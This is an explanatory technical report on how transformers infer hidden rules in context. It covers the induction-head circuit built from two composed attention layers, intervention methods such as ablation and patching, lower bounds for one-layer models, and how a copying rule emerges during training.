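# How transformers infer hidden rules in context, and whether composing attention layers explains out-of-distribution generalisation

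## What does it mean to infer a hidden rule, and when is a task outside the training distribution?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and after training the weights stay fixed. Such a model can still pick up a task from the prompt alone. Zhong (2025), in *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?*, gives this example:

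```
baseball is $#, celery is !%, sheep is &*, volleyball is $#, lettuce is
```

The right continuation is `!%`, but the rule is not stated in the prompt. The model has to treat the text as a list of objects, each followed by a label, and connect `!%` with celery. It has to use knowledge from training to group lettuce with celery, because the prompt contains no facts about vegetables. Then it has to produce `!%`, although "lettuce is" would ordinarily lead to a word like "plant" or "green".

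The four examples do not logically require this answer. They also fit a spelling rule: words ending in "ball" get the first symbol, words ending in "y" get `!%`, and everything else gets `&*`. Under that rule, lettuce gets `&*`. A model that answers `!%` is relying on a tendency, learned in training, to sort words by meaning.

In-context learning is the ability to do a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The hidden rule is the unstated pattern that generated the examples, and the model must infer it to continue them. If $f$ is the hidden rule, the prompt has the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_n$, and the model must supply $f(x_n)$ without seeing a description of $f$. In one such task, $f$ sorts objects into sports, plants and animals and then gives each category an arbitrary name. Six openly available models scored between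 45 and 90 per cent on it, where guessing would score a third. On the harder visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, ARC Prize lists scores of 93.8 to 95.8 per cent in November 2026 for the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. How models infer hidden rules is much less settled than whether they can.

### Five kinds of shift

A distribution here is a process for generating data, together with how often each outcome occurs. Zhong defines test data as in-distribution (ID) when $P_{\text{train}} = P_{\text{test}}$ and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two differ. Classical statistics mostly concerns the ID case, where a model that does well on a large sample from one source should do about as well on the next sample from it. It gives no such guarantee when the source changes.

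But a data source can change in many ways. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, list three common ways to build OOD tests: changing the length or distribution of the strings, putting counterfactual statements or unnatural symbols into a text, and constructing problems from deductive rules. Finer distinctions than these are useful.

| What changes | Example | What stays familiar |
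|---|---|---|
| Length | Copying segments of 25 tokens after training on segments of 10 to 19 | The rule and the tokens |
| Token distribution | All 64 tokens equally common, after training in which a few dominated | The rule and the vocabulary |
| Symbols | Categories called `!%` and `&*` in place of "plant" and "animal" | The objects, the categories and the format |
| Combination | The birthplace of a song's author, when training covered songs' authors and people's birthplaces separately | Each of the two facts |
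| Rule | Reversing a sequence, when training contained only copying | The tokens and the format |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which Song and colleagues trained very small transformers to copy repeated segments of token sequences. A token is usually a word or a piece of one, but here it is an item from a list of 64. A model that had only memorised which token tends to follow which would fail these tests when the frequencies changed, so passing shows that the model learned copying in a general form. But the rule is the same in training and test, since every training sequence contained a repeat to copy, so passing doesn't show that the model can infer a rule it never practised.

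The third row covers cases that differ widely in difficulty. `!%` is an odd name for plants, but its characters appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model has trained vectors for them. A new symbol whose vector was never trained is a much harder test.

The last two rows are hard to tell apart. Reversal is a new rule for a model that has only copied, but we could also describe it as a new combination of two familiar operations, finding a token and stepping to a neighbour, which would put it one row up. The choice depends on which parts we count as already known, and nobody has a full list of those for a large language model. The category prompt is ambiguous in the same way. No one taught the model this particular $f$, but $f$ can be split into a familiar sorting of objects and an arbitrary renaming.

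### Unseen text and unfamiliar kinds of text

Song and colleagues treat normal prompts as in-distribution (ID) and symbolised prompts, in which arbitrary symbols replace ordinary names or labels, as out-of-distribution (OOD). They call symbolised prompts OOD because the models are unlikely to have seen such prompts in training. Their own copying experiment shows why this is a weaker property than it sounds.

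Each sequence in that experiment has 64 positions, and each position holds one of 64 tokens, which allows about $4 \times 10^{115}$ different sequences. Training uses 50 sequences a step for 20,000 steps, or one million in total, so practically every ID test sequence is also new to the model. The two test sets differ because a different recipe produced the OOD set. Even so, calling the OOD sequences "outside" the training distribution is slightly loose. Random filler surrounds the repeated segments, and by chance it could extend a repeat from 19 tokens to 25, so the training recipe could produce any of the OOD sequences, though with extremely low probability.

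The experimenters wrote both recipes, so they can say exactly how the two differ. No one can do that for a model trained on most of the public web. Song and colleagues acknowledge this in general terms, writing that a "mathematical characterization of OOD data for natural languages remains elusive".

The exact string in the lettuce prompt almost certainly did not occur in the training corpus. But the corpus surely contained a lot of text of the same kind, in which an arbitrary mark stands for something and the reader has to work out what from its use. Examples include variables in program code, unknowns in school algebra, ciphers, keys to tables, and the strings of punctuation that stand in for swearing in comics. Song and colleagues also adapted the format of their symbolised prompts from a 2021 piece by Frieda Rong about GPT-3, so the idea was public before any of the six models came out.

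The experimenters picked the symbols arbitrarily, so a model could not have recalled "lettuce is `!%`" from training. Its training could still have included many examples of attaching arbitrary labels to things. It therefore seems safest to read "OOD", when applied to a prompt to a large language model, as "improbable under the training distribution by an unknown margin", and to rely on models with controlled training data for any stronger claim.

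### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. It first splits text into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of $d$ numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, $d$ is 768. The network then keeps one vector at each position, and each layer adds its results to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. All later layers can use what a layer adds, unless a layer in between cancels it.

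A layer has two parts. The first is self-attention, made up of several attention heads working side by side (12 in each of GPT-2's 12 layers). A head, at each position, takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. Write $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_r\right)}$$

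and the head then adds to the stream at position $t$ the vector

$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s .$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$, the QK circuit, gives every pair of positions a score, which determines where the head attends. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the first score rises to 5, its weight becomes 0.99, and the head in effect reads from a single position. The matrix $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. Because the two circuits are separate, a head can attend to a token because of one property and pass on quite different information about it.

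Both matrices are $d$ by $d$, but each is the product of two thinner matrices. In GPT-2, the 12 heads of a layer split the 768 dimensions between them, 64 each, so each head can read from and write to only a small slice of the stream. An earlier head may not write to the slice that a later head reads, but we can measure whether it does.

These formulas omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each step in working models. They also omit rotary position embedding, which many recent models use. It inserts a matrix between the two factors of $W_{QK}$ that depends on the distance between the two positions, which lets a head favour, say, the position just before. Song and colleagues treat that distance as zero in most of their analysis. They found no significant difference when they repeated the measurements on their small model at distances of 5 to 20.

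The second part of a layer is the feedforward network, $\widetilde{W}_1 \,\mathrm{ReLU}(\widetilde{W}_2 x_t)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network processes each position separately, and interpretability researchers have found that it stores much of what a model has memorised. After the last layer, another matrix and another softmax convert the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

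Only attention moves information from one position to another. In the lettuce prompt, the symbol `!%` is next to celery, several tokens before the end, so information about it can reach the end only through attention heads.

### Two senses of composition

Composition of attention layers means that a later head uses what an earlier head wrote into the residual stream. The formulas make this exact. Suppose a first-layer head has written $m_s = \sum_{r \le s} a_{s,r} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_r$ at position $s$. A second-layer head then finds $x_s + m_s$ there, and its score for attending from $t$ to $s$ includes the term

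$$x_t^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\, m_s = \sum_{r \le s} a_{s,r}\; x_t^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_r .$$

So the second head can choose position $s$ on account of a token that stood somewhere else, at $r$. The product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ governs how strongly. If it is close to zero on the vectors that matter, the second head's choice of position $s$ takes no account of what the first head wrote there, even though one sits directly above the other. A one-layer transformer has no such term at all. The best-known use of it is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. (Composition can also run through the other side of the score, or through what the second head passes on, but this is the case that matters most for copying.)

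Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model shows it by naming the birthplace of a song's author after learning separately who wrote the song and where that person was born. The term describes the model's behaviour, regardless of the internal mechanism that produces it.

Neither implies the other. Heads can compose while a transformer completes a memorised sentence, where nothing about the task is new, and a transformer with many composing heads may still get the song question wrong. Conversely, a model could answer the song question by writing the author's name first and then continuing from its own text, or by relying mostly on feedforward layers.

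This report examines the claim by Song and colleagues that transformers infer hidden rules by composing two self-attention layers, and that this is how they generalise beyond their training distribution. They posted their paper in August 2024 and published it in the journal PNAS in February 2025. They also argue that in large models, many earlier and later attention heads compose through one shared low-dimensional set of directions, called a bridge subspace.

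The paper's abstract describes OOD generalisation and composition as "tied together". Read strongly, this could mean that a transformer without composing layers cannot generalise OOD and one with them will. A weaker reading is that composition is one way among others to generalise OOD, and is important for tasks that involve matching and copying. The paper's list of limitations fits the weaker reading better, because it describes the hypothesis as a general conjecture drawn from induction heads and says that other components or mechanisms may exist.

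### Ablation and activation patching

Claims about what a component does should be tested by intervention, since a head may show a suggestive attention pattern without influencing the answer. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component, by zeroing its output or replacing it with an average, and measuring what gets worse. Song and colleagues set the attention weights of 50 chosen heads to zero, so that those heads output nothing, and compare the damage with the effect of removing 50 random heads. Removing any 50 heads might hurt a model somewhat, so only the extra damage is evidence about the chosen ones.

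Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later layers may never have received it in training. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), an interpretability software library, describes zero ablation as OOD by construction. This complicates the study of behaviour on OOD prompts, because an accuracy drop may partly reflect a network in a state it was never trained for. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, but generally recommend a more targeted method over both.

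That method is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one prompt's run into another's to see which ones change the answer. The lettuce prompt can serve as the clean version. The corrupted version swaps the labels of celery and sheep, so that the right answer changes from `!%` to `&*`. Everything else is the same, so any effect concerns the labels and not, for instance, the grammar of the list. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests which ones are sufficient to restore `!%`. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests which ones are necessary to maintain it, since replacing those destroys the answer.

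The two tests can disagree on the kind of circuit at issue here. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A previous-token head, which attends to the position just before the current one, copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The necessity test finds both parts. The sufficiency test, applied to one component at a time, finds only the neuron and so misses the first step of the composition. This is because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted, while restoring the neuron also restores the combined effect of its inputs.

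Conversely, redundancy can hide a component's contribution. Some models contain backup heads that take over when another head is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An ablation that changes little is therefore poor evidence that the component was inactive.

Researchers can test whether a whole proposed circuit is sufficient by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains, as *Retrieval and competition* (2026) does for a model of proteins. The test is demanding, and researchers run it less often than they could. Passing it does not show that the circuit is the smallest sufficient one.

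None of this isolates composition. Removing a head shows that the head matters, but it might matter for reasons unrelated to any earlier head's output. Path patching gets closer because it changes only what one component receives from another, so we can use it to test whether the receiving component uses that output. Evidence for composition in the strict sense has to come from path patching or from direct edits to the matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.

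*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to 6 billion parameters, finds that the choice of metric and corruption method can change which components look important. A patching result is also established only for the prompts that produced it. If a head proves necessary on prompts about sports and vegetables, its role needs to be tested again on longer prompts, with more unusual symbols, or under a different rule.

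## How can two attention layers copy a sequence they have never seen?

Copying is one of the simplest hidden rules. If a prompt contains the tokens A B C, then some unrelated tokens, then A B again, the right continuation is C. Song and colleagues used random tokens in their copying experiment, so the model must infer that C follows B from the prompt, not from statistics of the training data. A transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no feedforward networks can still copy correctly, and its circuit is small enough to work through by hand.

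### The circuit, step by step

Suppose the first A, B and C are at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the final A and B are at positions $t-1$ and $t$. Let $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_C$ be the embeddings of the three tokens.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head, so at every position it adds a transformed copy of the preceding token's embedding to the residual stream, whichever token that is. Position 3 then holds

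$$x_3 = e_C + W_{OV}^{(1)} e_B .$$

The second term is a trace of B. Every later position likewise carries a trace of its left-hand neighbour.

The second-layer head now has to choose where to attend from position $t$, which holds $e_B$. Its score for position 3 includes the term

$$e_B^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_B ,$$

in which the left-hand $e_B$ comes from the current token and the right-hand one from the trace. For a position that came after some other token D, the right-hand factor is $e_D$ instead. So if the product of the two matrices gives a high score to equal tokens and a low score to unequal ones, the head attends to position 3. It skips the earlier B and goes to the token after it. The head's OV circuit then copies $e_C$ to position $t$, and the output matrix turns that into a high probability for C.

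Once C is added to the text, it becomes the current token, and the model repeats the same steps to predict the token that followed C the first time. The circuit does not depend on the length of the repeated segment, which helps explain how a model trained on segments of at most 19 tokens can copy one of 25.

### Why like matches like

The simplest matrix that does the matching is a multiple of the identity. If $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} = \lambda I$, the score for comparing B with D is

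$$e_B^\top (\lambda I)\, e_D = \lambda\, (e_B \cdot e_D).$$

Suppose all embeddings have length 1. A token compared with itself then scores $\lambda$, and two different tokens score close to zero if their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions they usually are, because two random directions have a dot product of around 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. Song and colleagues describe the product in their trained model as roughly $\lambda I$ plus noise.

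How sharply the head attends depends on $\lambda$. With ten visible positions, one match, and a score of zero everywhere else, the match receives

$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + 9}$$

of the attention. That is about 94 per cent for $\lambda = 5$ and about 23 per cent for $\lambda = 1$, where a head with no preference would give it 10. The length of the prompt matters too. With 1,000 visible positions, $\lambda = 5$ puts only 13 per cent on the match, and it takes a $\lambda$ of about 9.7 to get back to 94. So although the form of the rule is the same at any length, its strength is a number fixed in training, and a circuit that is strong enough for short prompts may be too weak for long ones.

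Although the product should be close to $\lambda I$, the two matrices should not each be close to a multiple of the identity. If they were, the trace of B would look like the token B, and the head would attend to the earlier B and the current one as strongly as to C. A rotation avoids this. Let $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ be a rotation $R$, and let $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ be $\lambda R^\top$, which undoes the rotation. Their product is still $\lambda I$, so traces match as before. But a B that never went through the first head gets the score $\lambda\, e_B^\top R^\top e_B$, which is near zero when $R$ turns $e_B$ to a nearly orthogonal direction. The rotation also suppresses the terms that arise because the final B carries a trace of A.

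The code needs enough dimensions for each position to store its own token and its neighbour's trace without mixing them up. In a large model, each head can read and write only a small part of the residual stream, so the product can resemble the identity only within a low-dimensional subspace. This limit motivates the idea of a shared bridge subspace.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) uses symmetry to explain why training would produce something like $\lambda I$. Suppose that renaming all the tokens leaves the data distribution unchanged. If the model also starts out symmetric, then an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent keeps it treating all tokens alike. Its comparison matrix then has one value along the diagonal and one value everywhere else, so it is a multiple of the identity plus the same constant in every entry. The constant shifts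 every score equally, so the softmax cancels it.

The proof assumes that the first layer already copies neighbouring tokens, and it doesn't determine the size or even the sign of $\lambda$. It also doesn't cover Song and colleagues' training data, where some tokens are far more common than others, so renaming tokens changes the distribution. The near-identity in their model must therefore have another cause, most plausibly the copying task itself.

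### A rule in place of a table

The derivation does not depend on which token B is, so the same two matrices work for all 64 tokens, in any order.

A classical n-gram language model stores a probability for each next token after each possible run of preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, a table based on the last two tokens has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ rows. The shortest repeated segment in the training data is ten tokens long, and a table based on the last ten tokens has $64^{10}$ rows, or about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$, each with 63 free probabilities. By contrast, the two-layer transformer has an embedding dimension of 64, and its attention matrices hold $2 \times 4 \times 64^2 = 32{,}768$ weights. The embeddings and the output matrix add about 8,000 more.

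A practical n-gram model gets its probabilities by counting over a corpus. When the segments are random and new each time, most rows of its table would stay empty, which is a worse defect than the table's size. The induction circuit in effect counts over the prompt, so one earlier occurrence of "B C" is enough for it to predict C after B.

In this sense, the circuit generalises out-of-distribution (OOD). It requires sequences that repeat and embeddings on which the product acts like $\lambda I$, but token frequencies matter much less. A symbol whose embedding was never trained may not meet the embedding requirement.

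### How researchers found the circuit

The idea comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, they studied transformers with at most two layers and no feedforward networks, so they could multiply out the weight matrices and see what each path through the model does. In the two-layer model, they found second-layer heads that worked like the one above and named them induction heads. They traced these heads' behaviour to a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. In their terms, the key, which is the attended position's contribution to the score, is "computed from tokens shifted one token back".

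Elhage and colleagues checked the explanation in two ways. First, they ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless, and the heads still attended as predicted. Second, they examined the eigenvalues of the matrices that match and copy tokens. A matrix equal to $\lambda I$, with $\lambda > 0$, has only positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. The induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence of matching and copying but not proof, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens against themselves.

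Large models are much harder to read in this way, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to tokens that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token it attends to. Most later work, including that of Song and colleagues, also identifies induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens.

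The behavioural definition covers more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head can attend to previous copies of the current token and retrieve their positions. The induction head then attends one position later. This is also composition, but the information from the earlier head arrives at the current position rather than the position the induction head attends to. This mechanism requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream, which many recent models do not. A head's behaviour on repeated text is therefore good evidence that it does induction, but only weak evidence that it does so by matching shifted keys.

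Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones, and researchers have debated the proposal since.

### Why one layer falls short

In a one-layer transformer, the head at the final B computes its score for position 3 from $e_B$, $e_C$ and perhaps the distance between the two positions, so the score doesn't depend on which token came just before C. A head could attend a fixed distance back, but that works only if the sequence always repeats after the same interval, which varies in the copying data.

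Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the training data, and raise the probability of those tokens. For example, the tokeniser may keep " Ralph" whole in one place and split it into "R" and "alph" in another. After "R", the head attends to the earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". This relies on a stored association between the tokens, so it doesn't work on a random sequence.

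The stored associations are also inflexible. A single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because separate functions determine where it attends and what it writes.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the limitation into a theorem. Let a one-layer transformer have $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the induction task for all sequences of length $n$, even with only three different symbols, then

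$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and about $\log n$ bits, as long as there are no more than $n$ different tokens. The one-layer model therefore has to be exponentially larger.

The proof uses a game for two players. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob holds an index $i^*$. Alice may send Bob one message, after which Bob must name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Since she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must be at least $k$ bits long. Now they write a sequence together,

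$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

where $e_{i^*}$ is a question mark and every other $e_i$ is 0 (here $e_i$ is a symbol, not an embedding). The last token is a question mark too, so the correct induction output is whatever followed the earlier one, namely $f_{i^*}$.

In a one-layer model, a head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums over positions, and each term depends only on the last token and the token at one earlier position. Alice can add up the terms for her positions and send Bob the totals, which takes about $hmp$ bits in all. Bob then adds the terms for his own positions. If the transformer gives the right answer, Bob has the bit he wanted, so $hmp$ must be at least $k$ up to a constant factor, where $k$ is about half of $n$.

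This argument doesn't apply to two layers because the first layer mixes information from neighbouring positions. After it, the vector at the position of $f_i$ also depends on $e_i$, so Alice can no longer compute her share without knowing Bob's index. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a similar communication argument for another task, recognising correctly nested brackets.

The theorem concerns growth with $n$ and rules out very little at the sizes used in experiments. The one-layer model that Song and colleagues trained for comparison had one head and 64 dimensions. With 32-bit numbers, $hmp$ is 2,048, while a sequence of 63 tokens requires Alice to send only 31 bits, so the bound can't explain why that model failed to learn copying. The theorem also allows the model to use any function to encode its inputs and decode its outputs, including functions that pack a whole sequence into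 a vector and unpack it again. An ordinary attention-only transformer has no such functions, and the simpler explanation, that its keys lack the neighbouring token, fits the failure better.

A small change to the architecture tests that explanation. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at each position with the previous position's key, in a learned proportion. One-layer models, which had shown little in-context learning, then acquired it. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) mixed both keys and values in a similar way, and proved that a single such layer can represent an idealised induction head exactly. In an experiment with 8,000 different tokens, their one-layer model learned induction perfectly and much faster than a standard two-layer model, while a standard one-layer model struggled. Their model also learned induction with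 a width of only 8 dimensions, where the two-layer model did very badly. We would expect this if the standard circuit needs extra dimensions to hold the traces.

These results narrow the claim that out-of-distribution generalisation requires composition. Induction needs a key that depends on the preceding token. In a standard transformer, the natural way to get one is to add a second attention layer, but a model with keys already shifted by one token can follow the same rule without composing attention layers.

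### Matching more than one token

The circuit described so far matches only one token, which is often ambiguous. Suppose the sequence is drawn from a vocabulary of 64 equally common tokens, and one of the 50 earlier positions is the true match. On average, the current token will also appear about 0.8 times by chance among the other 49. If B has appeared once before C and once before E, a head that matches only B splits its attention between the two. To prefer C after "A B", the head has to match A as well.

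D'Angelo and colleagues analyse a circuit that does this. It has $k$ heads in the first layer, which copy the tokens one, two, and up to $k$ places back, and one head in the second layer, which compares the last $k$ tokens of the prompt with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position $s$. If $q_s$ of them agree, position $s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta q_s}$, where $\beta$ plays the part of $\lambda$. The predicted probability of a token $m$ is then

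$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\, x_s = m} e^{\beta q_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta q_s}} .$$

With an infinite $\beta$, only the best matches count, and if the full context has occurred before, the circuit simply counts what followed it. With a finite $\beta$, partial matches count too. Take $k = 2$ and ten earlier positions, of which one follows "A B", one follows B alone, and eight follow neither:

| Position | Tokens matched | Share at $\beta = 2$ | Share at $\beta = 5$ |
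|---|---|---|---|
| After "A B" | 2 | 78% | 99.3% |
| After B only | 1 | 11% | 0.7% |
| The eight others together | 0 | 11% | 0.04% |

If "A B" had not occurred before, and nine positions matched nothing, then with $\beta = 5$ the position after B would receive 94 per cent of the attention, as in the one-token example. So the circuit falls back on a shorter context when the longer one is missing, without a separate instruction.

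Designers of n-gram models have long used the same remedy, called smoothing, because long contexts are too rare to give reliable counts. A start-of-text token can provide another form of smoothing. If the head always gives that token a fixed share of its attention, the effect is like adding a small constant to every count, so no continuation has a probability of zero.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on sequences of five tokens, in which the next token depended, with some randomness, on the previous two. The trained models, including an ordinary one with feedforward networks, reproduced the predicted attention patterns. When contexts ending in the same token tended to have similar continuations, the models spread their attention over full and partial matches, and the attention matrices the researchers could read gave the most recent token more weight than the older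 one. A hand-built version with two trainable numbers predicted as well as the fully trained models. The construction uses one first-layer head for each token of context, but *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for contexts of any length.

Exact copying is therefore a limiting case of a softer form of induction. This matters for prompts like the one about lettuce in the previous section, where the current token, "is", has occurred four times. A head that matched only that token would divide its attention among four labels, two of which are `$#`, and would favour the wrong answer. Exactly matching the token before it doesn't help either, because "lettuce" hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt.

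But the score $\lambda\,(e_B \cdot e_D)$ depends on similarity, not strict identity. Suppose the embedding of lettuce has a dot product of 0.5 with that of celery and 0 with those of the other three objects, and $\beta$ is 5. Then the label after "celery is" gets about 80 per cent of the attention across the four labels. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models do something similar, matching tokens on more abstract features than identity.

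## When and how does a transformer learn the copying rule during training?

A transformer with two attention layers can copy, but it starts with random weights, and training rewards only correct predictions. Song and colleagues tracked a small transformer over 20,000 training steps to see when the copying circuit appears and whether out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation appears with it.

### The copying experiment

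The training data use 64 different tokens, whose frequencies follow a power law, so a few are common and most are rare. Each sequence is 64 tokens long and contains two copies of a segment of $L$ random tokens, placed at random positions. The length $L$ varies from 10 to 19 between sequences, and random tokens fill the remaining $64 - 2L$ places. The distance between a token and its copy ranges from 10 to 53 positions.

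The model has two attention layers with one head each, no feedforward networks, and an embedding dimension of 64. It otherwise uses standard components, including layer normalisation, rotary position embedding and dropout. It is trained to predict every next token, including the random ones that no model could predict.

Song and colleagues then tested the model on 5,000 in-distribution (ID) sequences and 5,000 OOD ones, in which all tokens are equally common and the repeated segment has 25 tokens. They measured error as the share of wrong predictions in the second copy, excluding its first few tokens because nothing marks where the copy begins and even a perfect copier needs a few tokens to recognise it.

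In the OOD test, the second-layer head never has to attend further back than it did in training. Sequences are still 64 tokens long, and the two copies lie 25 to 38 positions apart, well within the range of training distances.

Every OOD token was also in the training vocabulary. Training covered 64 million token positions, so even a token that filled one position in 10,000 would have occurred about 6,400 times. The model therefore had a trained embedding for every symbol in the test. The experiment shows generalisation to new frequencies and longer segments, but it didn't test new symbols.

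### From token frequencies to the rule

Song and colleagues found two phases of training. In the first, which they call weak learning, the model learned how common each token is and predicted the most common one regardless of the sequence. This lowered the ID error but not the OOD error, since a constant guess is wrong 63 times out of 64 when all tokens are equally common.

Both errors dropped abruptly at around step 2,000, after 100,000 sequences. This began the rule-learning phase, in which the model copied reasonably well on both tests. The OOD error ended up lower than the ID error. Song and colleagues attribute this to the longer segment in the OOD test, which gives a stronger signal. The test's equal token frequencies probably helped too, because common tokens often recur by chance, which can mislead a head that matches single tokens.

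A one-layer model trained on the same data never left the first phase. After 20,000 steps, its predicted probabilities almost exactly followed the power law on both the ID and OOD tests. It evidently made almost no use of the prompt, since a model that merely favoured tokens it had just seen would have given flatter predictions on the OOD sequences.

The abrupt change also occurred in larger models. Song and colleagues saw similar drops in a two-layer model with feedforward networks, a four-layer model with four heads per layer, and an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer.

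### Measuring the circuit as it forms

To see what changed inside the model, Song and colleagues tracked five measures during training. Two of them concern the weights. Let $W$ be the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$, which for copying should be close to a multiple of the identity. The diagonal score measures how far its diagonal entries stand out:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries} - \text{mean of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}} .$$

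A random matrix scores close to 0. A positive multiple of the identity scores $\sqrt{63}$ (about 7.9), the highest possible value for a 64-by-64 matrix.

The subspace matching score concerns the directions in the residual stream that the two heads use most. Let the columns of $V$ be the ten directions in which the first head writes most strongly, and the columns of $U$ the ten directions from which the second head's QK circuit reads most strongly. (Both come from a singular value decomposition.) The score is

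$$\sigma_{\max}(U^\top V),$$

the largest singular value of $U^\top V$. This is the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It equals 1 if the subspaces share a direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

But two unrelated subspaces would score far above 0. The score takes the best-aligned pair of directions, and two 10-dimensional subspaces offer a lot of pairs to choose from. For random subspaces of dimension $r$ in a space of dimension $d$, with both large and $a = r/d$ below one half, random-matrix theory gives

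$$\sigma_{\max} \approx \sqrt{4a(1-a)} .$$

With $r = 10$ and $d = 64$, this is 0.73. In a space this small, the typical value is lower, about 0.67, and most random pairs fall between 0.62 and 0.72.

Song and colleagues describe the two subspaces before the transition as similar to those at random initialisation. The score should therefore start at around two thirds, leaving only the top third of the scale for improvement, and a value of 0.7 would not be evidence of matching. The problem gets worse with larger subspaces, and at $r = 20$, another setting they tried, the formula gives 0.93.

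They also computed an average version of the score, the root mean square of all ten singular values. Its chance level is $\sqrt{10/64}$, or about 0.40, so it has much more room to rise than the main score. It showed qualitatively the same pattern and is better evidence of matching.

The other three measures look at what each part does:

- The previous-token score is the average attention from each position to the one before it. Song and colleagues computed it on completely random tokens, so that a high score can't depend on which tokens happen to be there.
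- The induction score is the average attention from each position in the second copy to the token that should come next, as found in the first copy. They computed it on the OOD sequences.
- The token matching ratio is the share of tokens whose embedding gets its highest score under $W$ when compared with itself. It leaves out all information about position.

The diagonal score, the subspace score and test accuracy all rose sharply at around step 2,000. After training, the first-layer head attended mostly to the previous position, even on random tokens, and the second-layer head attended to the token to be copied. Song and colleagues conclude that the first layer specialises in position and the second in token identity, and that composing the two makes out-of-distribution copying possible.

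The measures support that description of the finished circuit but provide much weaker evidence about how it formed. The changes happened at about the same time, so the curves can't show which drove the others. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how the matched subspace emerges during training.

### How much variety the rule requires

In the main experiment, almost every repeated segment is new. Song and colleagues also trained models on repeated segments drawn from a fixed pool, with new random tokens around the segments each time.

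With a pool of 1,000 segments, the model still learned the rule, and the measures looked much as before. With 750 segments, it needed more steps. Models trained on fewer than about 740 segments had not learned to copy OOD by step 20,000. With small pools, models often memorised the segments instead, so the ID error was low while the OOD error stayed high. In a model trained on 100 segments, both heads attended along fixed diagonals, regardless of where the repeat was.

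It makes sense that a small pool favours memorisation. A model that has memorised the segments can recognise one from its first few tokens and predict the rest in both copies. The copying rule helps only with the second copy, so memorising removes more of the training error when it is feasible.

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, found a similar effect in a classification task. Each sequence contains labelled items, followed by one more item whose label the model has to predict. The model can either memorise the label of every class or find a matching item in the prompt and use its label. More classes made the in-context strategy more likely. Reddy suggests that the two strategies develop at different rates until one of them has removed the error. Memorising takes longer when there are more classes, so the in-context strategy can finish first,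 leaving little error to drive memorisation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), as its title states, also explains the transition by rates of learning.

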